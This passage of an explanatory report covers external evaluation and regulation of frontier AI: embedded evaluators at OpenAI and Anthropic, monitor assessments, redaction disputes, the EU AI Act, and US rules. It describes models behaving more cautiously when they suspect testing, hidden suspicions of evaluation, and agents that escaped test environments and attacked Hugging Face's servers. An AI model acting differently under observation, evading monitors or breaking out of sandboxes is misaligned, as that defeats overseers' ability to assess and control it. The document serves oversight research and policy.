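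| What the evaluator may reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also cannot publish results about internal models. This restriction matters because Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators rests partly on the danger from unreleased models. However, the unredacted report will go to OpenAI's safety and security committee, which can halt a release. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to that committee.

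Apollo Research faces a further restriction on publishing what it learns from employees. According to the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, the team might establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

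The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire would have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might sell itself to OpenAI later.

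Critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

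Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the agreements because the company made them voluntarily. The two companies do differ, though it is early to compare them, since OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

### METR's two assessments

METR's proposal of October 2026 has two parts, and OpenAI intends to have METR carry out both. The first, an alignment assessment, looks for cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. It would cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR could sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. Within those limits, it would choose its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors had missed.

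The second part, a monitor assessment, examines whether the company would notice such behaviour. OpenAI has agreed to it only provisionally. METR's list of updates describes an earlier exercise in which two researchers found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

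The two results are more useful together. If a model misbehaves in 0.01% of a million runs and the monitors catch 90% of those cases, 10 of the 100 cases would go unnoticed. If the monitors caught only 50%, 50 would go unnoticed, even though the model was no worse.

This calculation assumes that the monitors catch real misbehaviour as often as they catch the examples used to test them. A model that hides its misbehaviour could make the first rate look too low and the second too high.

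### Minimum conditions for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to standardise the terms on which evaluators work. Transluce's *Governance* lists the forum's two main documents. The first, AEF-1, from December 2025, is a standard and checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers could then see, for example, that OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

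The second document, an open letter from September 18, 2026, calls on all developers of the most capable models to embed independent evaluators. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed it. Evaluators would gain more work and access if companies accepted the letter, but that doesn't make its conditions, such as the ban on pay tied to findings, unreasonable.

A checklist can reveal an evaluator's poor working conditions, but it can't make a company act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls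 during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, so it is much easier to test than a claim that the models are safe.

### Capture and redaction

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to see things the way the staff do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, raises this objection in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

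Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. This conflicts with his other point, since evaluators also make friends through the conversations they need for an audit. Working remotely would reduce the risk of capture, but the evaluators would learn less.

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that the New York Fed's supervisors were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. METR is in a weaker position than those supervisors, who had legal powers and a public employer, because it works at Anthropic by invitation.

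Money is probably a smaller problem for the nonprofits. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, earns money by helping businesses use AI, so an alarming report could hurt its sales. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

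The other main dispute is over redaction. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo said that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards doubts that the limit on removing unfavourable findings settles the matter, because she expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

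METR's first reports under the new arrangement, published on November 5, give some support to both sides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this disagreement.

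The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could plausibly have had both safety and commercial reasons for doing so, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

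Greater access may make heavy redaction more likely. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms, which gave Anthropic a veto over the whole text. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less confidential evidence to publish.

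The missing evidence matters more because experts disagree on how to interpret it. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so the field can't develop standards if it relies on opaque judgements. An accountant can publish an opinion without every invoice because other accountants know how to check invoices, but evaluators of advanced AI have no comparable method, so their conclusions are harder to trust without the evidence.

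### Models that recognise tests

Even with full access, evaluators can get misleading evidence from a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. In an experiment Transluce reported in August 2026, researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically when the user seemed to work at an AI company. This may be a particular problem for embedded evaluators, who work on company systems and could look like employees to the model.

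Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model has no suspicions just because it writes none down.

Some models write down their suspicions that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

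Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests on such a model and finds no misbehaviour. If the tests resembled real use, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.3%. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 40 runs in which it wrote down no suspicion are informative, and the limit rises to about 7%. That is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but the limit would be higher still if the model had unwritten suspicions in some of the 40 runs.

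Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being watched. Embedded evaluators are better placed than outsiders to do this because they may be able to read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. Steinhardt objects that random sampling does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. Tests are a useful addition to these records because they can put a model in situations it has not yet encountered.

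### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Desai, companies are to monitor risks and set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work, have internal teams fix the problems, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings and response.

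The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an independent assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could give a nonprofit months of access and the right to publish, while the other could pay a firm that had helped design its controls to write a short favourable report.

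OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. He notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. OpenAI could comply with the accord's wording without granting that access.

The signatories and the White House disagree about what should follow the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without specifying what they would require.

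## What public authorities require and can inspect

The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises. A public authority can demand records that a company would prefer to withhold, hear complaints from people the company has harmed, and order it to switch a system off.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, has the most detailed rules on monitoring. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring, according to *AI Act*, a guide from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. If the lender opened a branch in Ireland, its scoring model would be high-risk there, but its chat assistant would not. The main rule for the assistant would be that customers must know they are talking to a machine.

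### The chain of duties for a high-risk system

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend the system and alert the provider and the authority if it presents a risk |
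| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them |
| Correction (Article 79) | National authority | Evaluate a system that presents a risk, and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it |

An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also counts. Near misses do not count, so an authority will not hear about most of the warnings in a good incident log.

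The lender has both sets of duties for its scoring model. Suppose that in January 2028 it introduces a new version in Ireland. The new model relies heavily on postcodes and each month refuses 75 applicants who would have repaid, most of them from neighbourhoods with many ethnic minority residents. The incident might then unfold as follows:

1. On May 2, an analyst following the monitoring plan sees that approvals in those neighbourhoods have fallen, and traces the fall to the postcodes.
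2. The lender stops using the model and sends applications to loan officers. If it had bought the model, it would also have to tell the supplier immediately. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as within 24 hours.
3. The lender copies the model and its logs. Before telling the authority, it may not alter the model in a way that could hide the cause, so retraining has to wait.
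4. The lender reports the incident by May 17, which is 15 days after learning of it. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later.
5. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It also informs the European Commission and the bodies that enforce equality law.
6. If the authority finds that the model breaks the Act, it can give the lender up to 15 working days to correct the model or take it out of service.

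The time limit would have been 10 days if someone had died, and two days if the incident had disrupted critical infrastructure or harmed people's collective interests across several EU countries.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines the two strongest orders. A withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while a recall returns it to the provider or disables it for those who already have it. Only a recall would matter for the lender, because it doesn't sell its model.

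These time limits are a backstop. If the lender kept using the model until the authority's last deadline in mid-June, it would wrongly refuse about 108 more people (43 days at 2.5 a day). The lender's own response plan should stop these refusals on the first day.

It is also unclear whether the lender would have to report this incident. The draft guidance gives a very similar example, in which a model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. But it would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale", without defining that scale. This threshold is meant to spare authorities from reports that need no action, but it could also hide a pattern. If five lenders bought the same model and each wrongly refused 15 people a month, each might decide that its own number was too small to report.

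Financial firms have a narrower reporting duty than most. Other EU rules already require them to report major computer failures, so under the draft guidance the AI Act would require them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They can also build the monitoring plan into their existing risk controls, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* sets out.

The European Commission published the draft in September 2025. It had not published a final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The 24-hour and "large scale" interpretations could therefore still change, but the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are in the Act.

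### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed much of this. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU concluded that compliance was more burdensome than it had expected.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, including deployers' duties under Article 26 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
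| The same requirements for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Common template for monitoring plans | February 2, 2026, as a binding rule | September 2, 2027, as guidance with a voluntary template |

The template's new date leaves companies three months to use it before the first requirements begin. The EU made the template voluntary so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisations, but this will make plans from different companies harder to compare.

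It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The amendment postponed one part of the Act, but these two articles are in another part, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists both articles as already in force for AI in many regulated products, a year earlier than the original law provided. But the European Commission's FAQ gives only the later dates for high-risk obligations.

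The disagreement probably doesn't matter for now because, under another clause, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system now in use was on the market before then, so it is hard to find a provider that must already file reports. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

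That clause also gives the lender a bad incentive. If it keeps its current scoring model after December 2027 without significantly changing the design, it may never have to comply. It would have to meet all the duties if it switched to a new model, even if the old one had drifted badly and needed replacing.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The model behind the lender's assistant comes under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to that office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*.

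Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models and have a model removed from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The 2026 amendment added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, which could include the lender's assistant. The AI Office can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. For each day the developer refuses, it faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which is about €1.4 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year. National authorities would still supervise how the lender uses the assistant.

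The first major test of the Commission's powers may concern models that escaped from evaluation environments. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. "Testing in real world conditions" is not exempt, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model breaks out of a closed test and attacks a real system. The attack on Hugging Face reached real servers, but the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack. If the exemption covers such escapes, the law is weakest inside companies before release, where Apollo Research and others think some of the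 greatest danger lies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. An investigation could produce the first official answer about the exemption, though it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

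### American federal agencies

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the federal government has rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued a memorandum called M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to:

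- test each system before using it and assess its likely effects
- monitor its performance and any harm, including harm from changes in the system or its data
- train the people who operate it and keep them able to intervene
- give people who are harmed by a decision a way to appeal.

An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

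The limited evidence on compliance is not reassuring. The memorandum presumes that AI used in diagnosing or treating patients is high-impact, but the Department of Veterans Affairs did not classify the chatbots its clinicians were using that way. Each agency classifies its own systems, and a system wrongly left out of the high-impact category gets none of the later safeguards. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also found that 15 of the 20 federal agencies with AI inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

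### Medical devices already in use

The FDA monitors medical devices in use mainly through reports of harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA can order a recall, but manufacturers begin most recalls.

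Incident reporting works best for failures that somebody notices, such as a scanner catching fire. If software that reads scans begins to miss 12% of tumours instead of 10%, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and the decline may go unreported. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device after release, but it does not routinely require accuracy figures. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

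Recalls show that faults in medical AI devices often appear early. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may have been sound, or their faults may have gone unnoticed. Some medical AI has also been used without FDA authorisation, including Epic's original sepsis model.

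FDA rules make it easier to fix a model. A manufacturer can describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new application. This avoids the incentive that the EU's amendment creates to leave an old design unchanged.

### State laws and federal proposals

| Measure | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
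| Colorado's insurance rules | In force for life insurers since 2023, and for car and health insurers since 2025 | Insurers monitor their predictive models, including for drift |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | No general duty to monitor, but the attorney general can demand a description of a company's monitoring after a complaint |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers of the most capable models report safety incidents within 72 hours |
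| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Developers of the most capable models report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and join a public register |

Colorado's broader AI Act of 2024 would have been the closest American match to the EU's rules. It called for yearly reviews of systems that make important decisions, including decisions about lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and a presidential order of December 2025 singled it out for criticism. A lender in Colorado should check the current text before building a compliance programme around the 2024 version.

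California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a large gap because most of it requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use that attack to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. Arnold, who works at the legal research group LawAI, also wants authorities to be able to investigate what companies report.

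The FRONTIER Act would close part of the gap. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four kinds of incident don't require that any harm occurred. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

Unlike New York City's hiring law, California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, only disclosure of how developers use outside evaluators.

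### What authorities can do that auditors can't

An authority can sometimes require a company to test its AI under laws that aren't specific to AI. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, under existing consumer protection and fair lending law. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to test its models in future. Earnest could have ignored the same requirement if it had only been a recommendation from a hired auditor.

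| | Hired auditor | Public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sees what the contract allows | Can compel a company to provide documents, data and access |
| Complaints | Usually hears none | Can receive them from anyone who suspects a breach |
| Remedies | Recommends changes | Can order changes, recalls and fines |
| Expertise | The client can choose a specialist | Has to cover many kinds of system, and may need to hire specialists |
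| Speed | Can start when the client signs | Has to follow legal procedures and allow the company to respond |

An authority that receives 40 similar complaints about a lender from one neighbourhood has a reason to demand the lender's data. Relying on complaints fails, however, if people don't know that a company used AI, as happened in New York City.

These powers have little effect unless authorities have the staff to use them. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only five of the 27 countries that had notified the Commission of their main contact point, and three more whose choice was provisional. Ireland was among the five, so the lender would know which authority to contact.

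Suppose a national authority has ten investigators and each case takes one of them two months, so the authority can complete 60 cases a year. If companies in its country run 5,000 high-risk systems and each system has a reportable incident once every ten years, the authority will receive 500 reports a year and can properly investigate 12% of them. It will have to choose cases by severity, which is difficult to judge from reports submitted by the companies responsible.

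The AI Office has similar constraints. It has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. Under the amendment it is to have "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's budget. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the rules for the office's proceedings against AI systems, which were still a draft in November 2026. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors, which would add expertise, but it would then have to check their ties to the companies it investigates, since many specialists in advanced AI have worked for those companies or hope to.

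### The burden on small firms

The main objection to these duties is that much of their cost is fixed. If writing a monitoring plan, keeping records and taking legal advice cost €50,000 a year, that would be 0.5% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 million, but 0.005% for one with a turnover of €1 billion. The small firm might drop a useful product or decide not to build it.

The EU has partly accepted this argument. Small firms can use simplified technical documents and, in many cases, simpler quality controls. The 2026 amendment extended some of this relief to firms with up to 749 employees. Maximum fines are also lower for small firms. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, and Burges Salmon notes that small firms face the lower amount and large firms the higher. The firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €300,000, and the firm with €1 billion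 up to €30 million.

Supporters of the duties can reply that most small firms will never be subject to them. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A firm's size is also a poor guide to the harm it can do, since ten people can build a scoring model that fifty lenders use. A firm that already monitors its model properly needs only a few extra hours to report a serious incident.

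The replies are stronger for reporting than for the rest of the paperwork. Whatever the law requires, a small lender needs to know whether its model is refusing the wrong people, so it would bear much of the cost of monitoring even without regulation. Legal uncertainty is a greater burden on small lenders because, unlike large banks, they can't pay lawyers to decide whether 75 refusals are "large scale". A final definition with worked numbers would probably help small firms more than the delay, which large firms also receive.
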